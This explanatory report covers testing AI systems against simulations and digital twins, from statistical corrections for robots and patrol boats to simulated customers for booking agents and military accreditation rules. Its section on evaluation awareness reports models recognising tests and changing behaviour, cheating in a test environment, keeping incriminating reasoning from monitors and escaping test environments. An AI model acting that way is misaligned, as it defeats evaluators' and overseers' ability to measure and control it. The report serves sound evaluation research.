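$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_S}{n}$$

Here σ<sub>R</sub> and σ<sub>S</sub> are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, and ρ is the correlation between them across the pairs. Extra simulated runs shrink only the first fraction. The numerator of the second fraction is the variance of *R* − *S*, which shrinks only when the results within each pair agree more closely. An estimate from the real trials alone has a variance of σ<sub>R</sub><sup>2</sup>/*n*, so even with unlimited simulated runs, the combined estimate has a lower variance only if ρ is larger than σ<sub>S</sub>/(2σ<sub>R</sub>), which is 0.5 when the two standard deviations are equal.

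When each result is 0 or 1, the variance of *R* − *S* depends on how often the twin and reality disagree. If *b* is the share of pairs in which the model succeeds on the water but fails in the twin, and *c* is the share in which it fails on the water but succeeds in the twin, the variance is *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>.

Suppose the engineers compare each of two candidate twins with the same 100 real encounters. Each twin also simulates 10,000 more encounters, with the same success rate as in its 100 paired runs, so both combined estimates are 80%.

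| | Twin A | Twin B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success in both | 76 | 78 |
| Success only on the water | 4 | 2 |
| Success only in the twin | 12 | 3 |
| Failure in both | 8 | 17 |
| Correlation ρ | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 95% margin, real trials alone | 7.8 points | 7.8 points |
| 95% margin, combined estimate | 7.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Real trials needed for the same margin | 103 | 311 |

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For Twin A it is

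$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.16 - 0.08^2}{100}} \approx 0.077$$

and for Twin B it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.05 - 0.01^2}{100}} \approx 0.044$$

Twin A matches the real outcome in 84 of 100 trials, but its 10,000 simulated runs add only about as much precision as three more real trials would. A million more runs would leave the margin of error at 7.7 points. Twin B disagrees with the real outcome in only five of the 100 trials, and combining its runs with those trials gives the engineers the precision of about 310 real trials.

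A correct average doesn't make a twin useful for this purpose. If a twin matched the real success rate of 80% but its successes were unrelated to the real ones, the two would disagree in about 32% of encounters. The combined margin would then be 11.1 points, wider than the margin without the twin. A twin with a large but consistent error can still help. Suppose the engineers measure the distance at which the model first detects a craft, and the twin always overstates it by 20 metres. The correction is then the same in every pair, so a few pairs are enough to measure it. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a constant difference like this as the ideal case for the method.

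The margin for Twin B is uncertain because it rests on only five disagreements. The true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, and at 11% the margin would be about 6.5 points. Twins of similar quality are hard to tell apart. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), distinguishing between two correlations takes several hundred pairs.

### Control variates

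The engineers can also rely on the twin only partly. As in the tuned version of prediction-powered training, they multiply both of the twin's averages by a coefficient, here β:

$$\hat{\mu}_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i + \beta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{S}_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i\right]$$

Statisticians call this the method of control variates. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed β, and its variance is

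$$\frac{\sigma_R^2 - 2\beta\rho\,\sigma_R\sigma_S + \beta^2\sigma_S^2}{n} + \frac{\beta^2\sigma_S^2}{N}$$

This is a parabola in β. Setting its slope to zero gives the best coefficient and the lowest variance:

$$\beta^* = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\rho\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_{\beta^*}) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

For Twin A, the best coefficient is about 0.53, which lowers the margin from 7.7 to 7.1 points, equivalent to running about 123 real trials. For Twin B, it is 0.85, which lowers the margin from 4.4 to 4.3 points. With unlimited simulated runs, each real trial counts as 1/(1 − ρ<sup>2</sup>) trials, where ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 real trials equivalent to 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them equivalent to 526.

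By this formula the twin can never hurt, but the formula assumes that the engineers know the best coefficient. In practice they estimate it from the same few trials. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the cost of this. When both kinds of result follow a bell curve and simulated runs are unlimited, the method beats the real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

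This threshold is about 0.10 for 100 trials, 0.24 for 20 and 0.35 for 10. Below it, the error in the coefficient adds more uncertainty than the twin removes.

Estimating the coefficient from the same trials can also make the margin too narrow. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with 20 labelled examples and predictions that had a 0.81 correlation with the true labels. The resulting intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labelled examples alone. Engineers can avoid this by splitting the trials in half and applying the coefficient estimated on each half to the other. The split raises the required correlation to about 0.14 for 100 trials and 0.35 for 20.

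### Savings on real robots and cars

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used the combined estimate to evaluate two policies for a robot arm that picks up objects. The first had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. The second was π<sub>0</sub>, a general robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They also simulated up to 2,100 other objects from a public library.

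In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied control variates to self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. For the cars, Nvidia's researchers reconstructed recorded drives in a simulator and compared measures such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. For the robot, they compared how much its speed differed from the commanded speed over two seconds.

| Test | Pairs | Further simulated runs | Correlation | Result |
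| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm, tomato policy | 60 | 700 | 0.70 | Over 25% of real trials saved |
| Arm, π<sub>0</sub>, four starting positions | 60 | 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% of real trials saved |
| Arm, π<sub>0</sub>, three starting positions | 60 | 2,100 | −0.05 | No saving |
| Cars at intersections, nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | Same precision as 807 real scenes |
| Four-legged robot, speed error | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

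The two tests of π<sub>0</sub> differ only in one starting position, which was much harder than the others both in simulation and on the real robot. With that position included, the simulator could predict many of the failures. Without it, the robot's average real score was 98%, the simulator couldn't predict the few remaining failures, and the real-minus-simulated difference had twice the variance of the real scores. A twin may therefore save very few trials when a system is already nearly perfect, which is when a team most wants to prove that failures are rare.

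Simulation saves fewer real trials on the arm than the variance formula suggests. For the tomato policy, the formula implies that 60 pairs are worth more than 100 real trials, but the published intervals imply about 80. Badithela and colleagues use intervals whose guarantee, unlike that of the 1.96 rule, holds even for small samples. These intervals have to allow for the full range of possible values, which can be wider for a corrected score than for a plain score between 0 and 1.

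A robot can succeed once and fail the next time from the same position, so one real run and one simulated run often disagree by chance. To get a useful correlation, the team also used the same random seed for both and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly shifted positions for every real starting position. The patrol boat's engineers could similarly simulate each recorded encounter 20 times with different waves and average the results.

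The test with four starting positions also shows how the further runs can introduce bias. In simulation, π<sub>0</sub> averaged 82.0% on copies of the real objects and 77.2% on the library objects. It averaged 82.5% in the real trials, but the combined estimate is about 78%. The library objects were probably harder. If so, the combined estimate describes a different mix of objects from the one in the real trials.

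For the cars, the number of simulated scenes was the main limit. At a correlation of 0.995, adding 10,000 simulated scenes instead of 781 would have made the 138 real scenes as informative as about 5,900. Such close agreement is easier to reach when a simulator reconstructs a recorded drive and the car behaves much as it did in the recording. It would be harder on the water, where the engineers would have to recreate each wave.

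The four-legged robot's simulator was almost no help by itself, so Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They write that reducing the variance as much without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. However, the variance fell by only about 6%, which is equivalent to running about 6% more tests. The 38% figure appears to come from a calculation in which 145 pairs of real and simulated tests match the precision of 200 real tests. That calculation leaves out the 50 pairs used to train the small model, which bring the total to 195.

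### Estimates without exact pairs

Exact pairs of real and simulated runs are often impossible to get. To recreate a real encounter, the engineers need to know the kayak's position, speed and temperature, and the crew may not have measured all three.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the twin's result with a prediction. A neural network learns to predict the real score from a description of the scene, using any related data, such as simulator runs, tests in other places or tests of older versions. The estimate is the average prediction over many unscored scenes, plus the average difference between real and predicted scores in the real trials. For the patrol boat, the unscored scenes could be ordinary harbour footage in which nobody has checked what the model missed.

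One experiment with this method used a driving program trained in the United States and meant for Germany. The predictor was trained on American test results and some German ones, then applied to 86,848 unscored German scenes. The variance fell by 15 to 20%, the same reduction as running about 18 to 25% more German tests. In another experiment, results from five older versions of a program helped assess the newest one. The variance fell by 38.4%, so 200 tests gave about the same variance as 325 would have without the older results. The German scores compared planned paths with recorded ones, and the newest version was tested in a simulator that stood in for reality, so neither experiment tested a program on the road.

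Chen and Weng also do without pairs. Their method tests every possible success rate μ by betting against it, much as Tao and colleagues bet against the hypothesis that a synthetic dataset is useless. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 for each candidate rate, and each real result *y* changes it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} \times \big(1 + \lambda\,(y - \mu)\big)$$

The gambler sets the stake λ before seeing each result, using the average and spread predicted by a set of simulators. Suppose the simulators predict a success rate of 80% and the candidate rate being tested is 50%. In the simplest version, the stake is 1.2, so a success multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.6 and a failure multiplies it by 0.4. Seven successes in a row raise the wealth to more than 20 times its starting value, which rules out 50% at 95% confidence. The confidence interval contains the rates that have not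 been ruled out. After each trial, the method gives more weight to the simulators that predicted the results well.

Only real results change the wealth, so the interval stays valid however bad the simulators are. If the simulators wrongly predict 50%, the gambler bets nothing against that candidate, and the interval stays wider than necessary. The engineers can check the interval after every trial and stop when it is narrow enough. Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower on average than those of competing methods, and 32% narrower with at most 30 trials. Their comparison does not include the method of Badithela and colleagues.

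In two of their experiments, which replayed earlier robot tests, they had no simulators of the robots and instead used hundreds of artificial distributions with a wide range of averages and spreads. Much of the improvement must therefore come from betting well rather than from knowledge of the robots. An earlier method in Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, weights each real trial by the size of the bet on it and gives a single estimate without an interval. It beats a plain average only if the weighting reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it adds.

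A different limit applies when an AI judge supplies the approximate scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of true labels that testers need.

### What the correction requires

The crew has to draw the real encounters at random from the conditions in which the boat will operate. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) does this for robot arms by drawing all the test scenarios first and then choosing at random which ones to run on the real robot. If the patrol boat's crew goes out only on convenient evenings, the correction applies only to such evenings. Encounters on the same evening also share weather and water temperature, so 100 encounters over two evenings provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

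Crews may still want to concentrate on difficult conditions, but the engineers then have to weight the results by how common each condition is, as they do with simulated tests.

The engineers also have to treat the simulated copies exactly like the further runs. Suppose they use Twin A and, after each real trial, adjust the copy's waves and temperatures until the model gets the same result as on the water. Every difference is then zero, so the correction is zero too. The model still succeeds in 88% of the 10,000 further runs, which had no such adjustments, so the estimate is 88% with a margin of about 0.6 points, although the model actually succeeds 80% of the time. To avoid this, the engineers should recreate each encounter from measurements, without looking at the result.

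Engineers should not base the estimate on paired trials they have already used to retrain the detection model or calibrate the twin, as with any independent test set. A retrained model also needs a new correction, because it may respond differently to simulated images. The engineers can use old pairs to train a predictor like the one in *X4Val*, but the final estimate needs real trials that were not used to train either the new model or the predictor.

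### Fog and other conditions missing from the trials

Suppose a fifth of all encounters happen in fog, but the crew ran its 100 trials in clear weather because fog was too dangerous. In clear weather, the model succeeds in 80% of encounters on the water and 81% in Twin B. In fog, it succeeds in 30% on the water and 75% in Twin B.

| | Clear weather | Fog | All encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
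| Share of encounters | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Success in Twin B | 81% | 75% | 79.8% |
| Success on the water | 80% | 30% | 70% |

The paired trials give a correction of −1 point, so the combined estimate is 78.8%, with a margin of 4.4 points. The true rate, 70%, is well below that range. More trials in clear weather would narrow the margin but not remove the error, because the formula applies the clear-weather correction to the foggy runs, and the pairs provide no evidence about whether that correction holds in fog.

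Random sampling would put about 20 foggy encounters among the 100, but it can miss rarer conditions. If fog occurred in 1% of encounters, 100 random trials would contain none 37% of the time. The overall estimate could then be off by at most about one percentage point, even if the model never found anything in fog, but the authority would not know that the model was useless in those conditions. Luo and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method and suggest estimating performance separately for particular operating conditions.

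An opponent's new tactic is harder to deal with, because its frequency can change as soon as the system enters service. For example, a smuggler may learn to cover a warm engine with wet canvas. That disguise appears in no earlier trial, but it could be common next month.

Physical law can limit what the model can detect in such conditions. In uniform fog, thermal contrast falls by the same fraction over every metre. The engineers can measure this loss by putting their heated panel on the quay on a foggy night, with nobody on the water. Suppose the panel's contrast is 60 grey levels up close and 30 at 100 metres. A dinghy with a contrast of 40 levels up close would then have about 15 at 140 metres. If the model needs 15 levels, it will miss dinghies beyond that distance in such fog.

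This calculation is more reliable when it predicts failure at long range than when it predicts success at short range, because the law describes the heat that reaches the camera, not how a neural network responds to a blurred shape it has never processed in real footage. The engineers can use the same method to calculate how much heat wet canvas hides, but no physical law predicts how many smugglers will use it.

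The engineers can also test the parts of the system separately. They might check the camera in a fog chamber, run the detection model on real foggy footage of moored boats, and measure how often the officer notices a mark on the screen. Suppose these parts fail in 10%, 10% and 5% of cases. If the failures never coincide, the system fails 25% of the time, and if they coincide as much as possible, it fails 10% of the time. The success rate is therefore between 75% and 90%, whether or not the failures are independent.

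That range holds only if each part receives the same inputs in its test as it would at sea. Tests on moored boats leave out rolling, and tests in a fog chamber leave out salt spray on the lens. Testing the parts separately can also miss faults in the connections between them.

The engineers can examine the remaining unknowns with a sensitivity analysis, varying an assumption to see when the decision would change. They can run the model in many plausible twins with different fog densities and droplet sizes, like the sets of twins that Ruah and colleagues use for training. If the model does well in all of them, the exact fog settings matter little, though all the twins may still leave out the same effect.

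They can also vary the size of the twin's error directly. Chen and Weng describe an earlier method that assumes a maximum gap between simulation and reality and calculates a bound from it. The bound is valid only if the assumption is correct, and a more cautious assumption gives a weaker bound. Suppose Twin B overstates success in fog by *g* percentage points. Ignoring sampling error, the overall success rate is then

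$$0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times (75 - g) = 79 - 0.2\,g$$

If the authority requires 75%, the model passes as long as *g* is no more than 20 points, which means a success rate of at least 55% in fog. The paired trials in clear weather can't show whether the model reaches that rate. The crew could test this by mooring a kayak with a heated dummy in it and approaching it slowly on foggy days. If the model found the kayak in only 6 of 20 independent approaches, a true rate of 55% or more would be very unlikely, since a rate that high would produce so few successes at most about 2% of the time.

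## Language-model agents tested in simulated workplaces

Suppose the port authority also wants a language-model agent to handle berth bookings. Such an agent is a program in which a language model reads messages, selects an action, and carries it out through software, for example by changing a booking or sending an email. The agent will work with databases, other programs and people, so its simulator has to imitate those instead of waves and rain.

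### Tools, files and customers

The agent's tools are functions it can call, for example to look up a boat or issue a refund. The engineers can connect these tools to a disposable copy of the database, so that cancelling a booking removes it from the copy. They can also fill folders with invented invoices, give the agent an account with the permissions it would have at work, and replace network services, such as card payment, with stand-ins that return plausible replies. A second language model usually plays the customers.

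τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task consists of a customer's goal, a database and the company's rules. The simulated customer receives the goal and writes to the agent, which replies and calls its tools. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and gives a score of 1 or 0.

Developers can also use the same environment for training. They let the agent try thousands of times, resetting the database between attempts, and use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Before release, they test the agent on tasks withheld from training. But if the training and the test use the same simulated customers and scoring program, errors in either affect both the training and the test, as with the robots that learned to slide along walls.

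The scoring program can be a serious source of error. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play τ-bench's customers and then asked them how it went. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successes, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Some of these disagreements may be the participants' mistakes, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record. Still, an agent trained on this score would learn to score well, often without satisfying the customer.

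Simulated workplaces are often not digital twins. τ-bench isn't one because its airline and shop don't exist. A copy of the port authority's booking system, with its real berths, rules and permissions, would be a twin if the engineers refreshed it every night. The term would fit only loosely if they made the copy in March and still used it in October, after the authority had changed its cancellation rules. Even a nightly refresh updates only the records and rules, so the simulated customers may still behave differently from the port's real ones.

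### Simulated customers compared with people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people online to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones. Its success rate was lower than with people when the customer was played by any of four models specially trained to imitate people or users, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty following the task instructions.

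The table compares people with GPT-4o in the role of the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tend to give all their information at once. A simulated skipper might begin with the boat's name and length, the booking number and the new dates, whereas a real one might just write "can I come a day later?", and the agent would have to find out which booking they meant.

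A simulated customer can behave unlike a person and still give roughly the right success rate. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared success rates at each level. With GPT-4o as the customer, success rates differed from those with human customers by 9.6 percentage points on average, while rates with different groups of people differed from each other by 8.1. In a small trial with another model, instructions based on the study's findings made some of the simulated customer's habits more human but raised the average error from 18 points to 29.

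Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers understated an agent's success with real people on some tasks and overstated it on others. They ran τ-bench's shop tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked 18 tasks, three at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each tried four of the tasks with the same agent. The simulated success rate averaged 50% by design, close to the 45.2% rate with American participants, but the gaps were larger at some difficulty levels. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with Americans.

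The result for the hardest tasks partly reflects how the researchers chose them. An agent that can complete a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent would have done better on some of these tasks in a second set of simulated runs too. This selection effect can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, though each level had only three tasks.

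The choice of simulated customer also affects the measured success rate. When the team ran all 115 shop tasks with the same agent, it succeeded in 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore report an improvement of about nine points by changing only the simulated customer.

A single success rate can also hide differences between groups of customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who speak Standard American English, but 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the older African American Vernacular English group had only 22 participants. The simulated average of 50% is about right for the Standard American English speakers overall, but more than ten points too high for the African American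 Vernacular English speakers. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

The agent also fails for different reasons with people than with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually at fault. However, these people were playing customers with invented orders, and may have forgotten part of the request. Real customers are less likely to forget what they want, so success rates with role-players may be too low. Both studies also used agents that newer models have since surpassed.

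Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The port authority could ask 100 boat owners to repeat some of the simulated tasks and use the results as paired trials to correct the simulated success rate. It should recruit the kinds of customers it serves, including those who write poor English or lose patience.

### How often models recognise a test

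Language models can also infer that they are in a test and behave differently because of it. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". For example, a booking agent might notice that every customer has a perfectly formatted booking number, conclude that nobody will really lose a berth, and take less care. The patrol boat's detection model may also respond differently to simulated images, but only because their pixels differ from those in real images.

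*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability by giving 12 models records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether someone needed the output or was measuring the model's performance. The researchers calculated the probability that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three American companies scored higher than its predecessors. The paper also cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

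These scores depend partly on where the real conversations come from. All the models tested for this effect rated conversations written by one Claude model as more like real use than those written by other models. A benchmark that takes its real conversations mainly from one company's models can therefore rank models in the wrong order.

Ordinary tests can be very easy for a model to recognise. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test, and mistook only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified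 came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested without being prompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the type, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in such a test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model's written reasoning doesn't show every case in which it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and didn't always say so.

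Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Research cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found that models that remark on being tested tend to refuse more requests and get inflated safety scores. This correlation doesn't show that recognizing a test causes the refusals, because a crude request for help with a crime both looks like a test and deserves a refusal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which remarks about being tested had little effect on what models did next.

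Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are stronger evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one in which researchers adjusted models' internal signals of being in a test. This changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction differed between models.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a more specific cause in what agents believe a test is for. They studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially.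 Correct and incorrect purposes moved its success rate in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence revealed both that this was a test and roughly what the test measured.

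Testers therefore can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer, and they can't correct every score by the same amount. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for leaving this effect out of its report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs of test recognition linked to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the report gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

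The engineers could run the booking agent on the same tasks with and without a sentence saying that it is in a test, and with different stated purposes. If the agent gives unauthorised refunds in 10% of runs without the sentence and 1% with it, the lower figure is a poor guide to its behaviour at work. If the two figures match, the agent may still have recognised the test in both cases.

### Simulating a release in advance

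OpenAI tries to keep its tests from looking like tests by starting from real conversations. It takes a random sample of conversations with its current model, automatically stripped of identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model checks these replies for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of replies showing each kind to forecast how often it will occur after release, and later compares the forecast with real use.

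Williams and colleagues tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The simulated conversations looked much more like real use to GPT-5.2 than traditional tests did. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations on all three measures of evaluation awareness.

When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. A traditional set of difficult prompts covers only the kinds that involve disallowed content. For those, the simulation was right in 92% of cases and the difficult prompts in 54%. Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates had hardly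 changed.

The worst forecast was for a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model. Without them, the largest error in any forecast would have been a factor of about 2.5.

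The simulation keeps the user's earlier messages fixed and ends after one reply, so it is an open-loop test and can't show how users would respond to the new model. It can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

Agents are harder to simulate because a single reply may involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 tasks that employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. When the unreleased model ran a command that needed no outside resources,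 the imitator could run it on the copy and return the real result.

To test realism, GPT-5.4 compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so a different or stronger model might notice flaws that it missed. This environment is closer to a digital twin than τ-bench is because it copies one organisation's systems, but each copy represents a past moment.

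OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Monitors that read this reasoning could therefore miss more of its misbehaviour, so the drop in flags may overstate the improvement. Realistic test environments also need secure boundaries. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that year that agents had got out of test environments.

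The port authority could use its own correspondence in the same way, cutting off each of last season's email exchanges after a customer's message and having the agent write the next reply with tools connected to a copy of the database from that day. Recent emails from its own customers would probably work better than a public collection. When Williams and colleagues started from public conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. But staff answered last season's emails, and customers may write differently once they know a program is replying.

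## Accepting the evidence, fielding the system and monitoring it

The port authority now has results from thousands of simulated patrols, a smaller set of paired trials, and separate tests of some parts in fog. Before the manager can rely on the simulated results, someone has to decide whether the twin is good enough for this purpose. Weapons testers call that decision accreditation, and the US military has detailed rules for it.

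### Accrediting a simulation for one use

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which explicitly covers digital twins, applies when testers want to use simulated results in place of live data that a test would otherwise require. For operational tests, the military service's own test agency decides whether to accredit a simulator, so a contractor can't accredit its own.

The agency has to set its acceptance criteria at the beginning, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. The engineers then plan live tests that can show whether the simulation meets those criteria. The manual doesn't specify the numbers, so the agency has to choose them. The port authority might require the twin's detection rate to be within five percentage points of the real rate for small craft up to 200 metres away in dry weather. If it chose the limit after seeing the results, it might be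 tempted to set it at ten points to accept a twin that was eight points off.

The live data must come from conditions that match the simulated ones and cover as much of the intended use as possible. Testers also have to work out beforehand how many trials they need, usually with a power analysis, which calculates how likely a test is to give a clear answer. Suppose the twin is unbiased and disagrees with reality in 5% of paired trials, and the authority will accept it if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates lies entirely within five percentage points of zero. The twin would pass only about a third of the time with 100 pairs, because the interval would usually be too wide, but almost nine times in ten with about 260.

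Engineers must not validate a simulation with data they used to build, fit or train it. For example, the patrol boat's twin fits the calm-evening footage equally well with a camera gain of 10 or 20, but a rainy recording left out of the fitting could show that one of these values is wrong.

Testers should also plan their live trials to keep extrapolation to a minimum. For conditions without live data, the manual suggests varying the simulation's assumptions, comparing it with a more detailed model, or asking experts to review it. Testers may also validate the parts separately or extrapolate from physical law, as the port authority could for the loss of contrast in fog. They then have to state the limits of the result, and in some cases the lack of live data may prevent accreditation for those conditions. The manual doesn't define these cases, so the decision is largely left to the agency's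 judgement.

The final report has to include estimates of both the statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers add runs, and the systematic uncertainty from constant errors, which more runs don't reduce. For example, the twin might make every dinghy half a degree too warm. The engineers could estimate the effect by making the simulated dinghies half a degree cooler. If the detection rate fell from 81% to 74%, they would report a possible error of seven percentage points, even if the statistical margin were below one point.

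Accreditation for the patrol boat might then let the authority use the twin to estimate how often the model finds kayaks and dinghies up to 200 metres away, in dry weather and waves below half a metre. It would not cover rain or a new camera height. If the engineers later wanted to use the twin for either, the agency would have to review the evidence for that use. Accreditation must also come before the official simulated runs, although the Pentagon's test office can waive this requirement for programmes it oversees.

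### Four datasets, one of them secret

A companion, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers the testing of AI. It divides the data into four sets.

| Dataset | Use | Do the developers have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Fitting the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well it learns and tuning its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes, shared with the testers |
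| Independent test | Estimating performance in operation | No |

The independent test set can't share any items with the other three. It should represent real operations and include faulty inputs and kinds of examples absent from the training data. Testers choose the set with help from a "trusted agent", whom the programme manager and the test organisations appoint together, and should enlarge it over time.

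The manual lets this set contain real data, synthetic data or both. Synthetic data can cover kayaks in heavy rain at night, which worry the port authority most and which real footage alone would leave out. On the day of the test, testers can also generate new scenes that the developers can't have seen.

The test data may be independent of the training images but not of the simulator that made them. New scenes from the same twin meet the manual's rule because they share no images with the training set. But if the model has learned to find craft by a bright edge that the twin's graphics software adds, it will also do well on those scenes.

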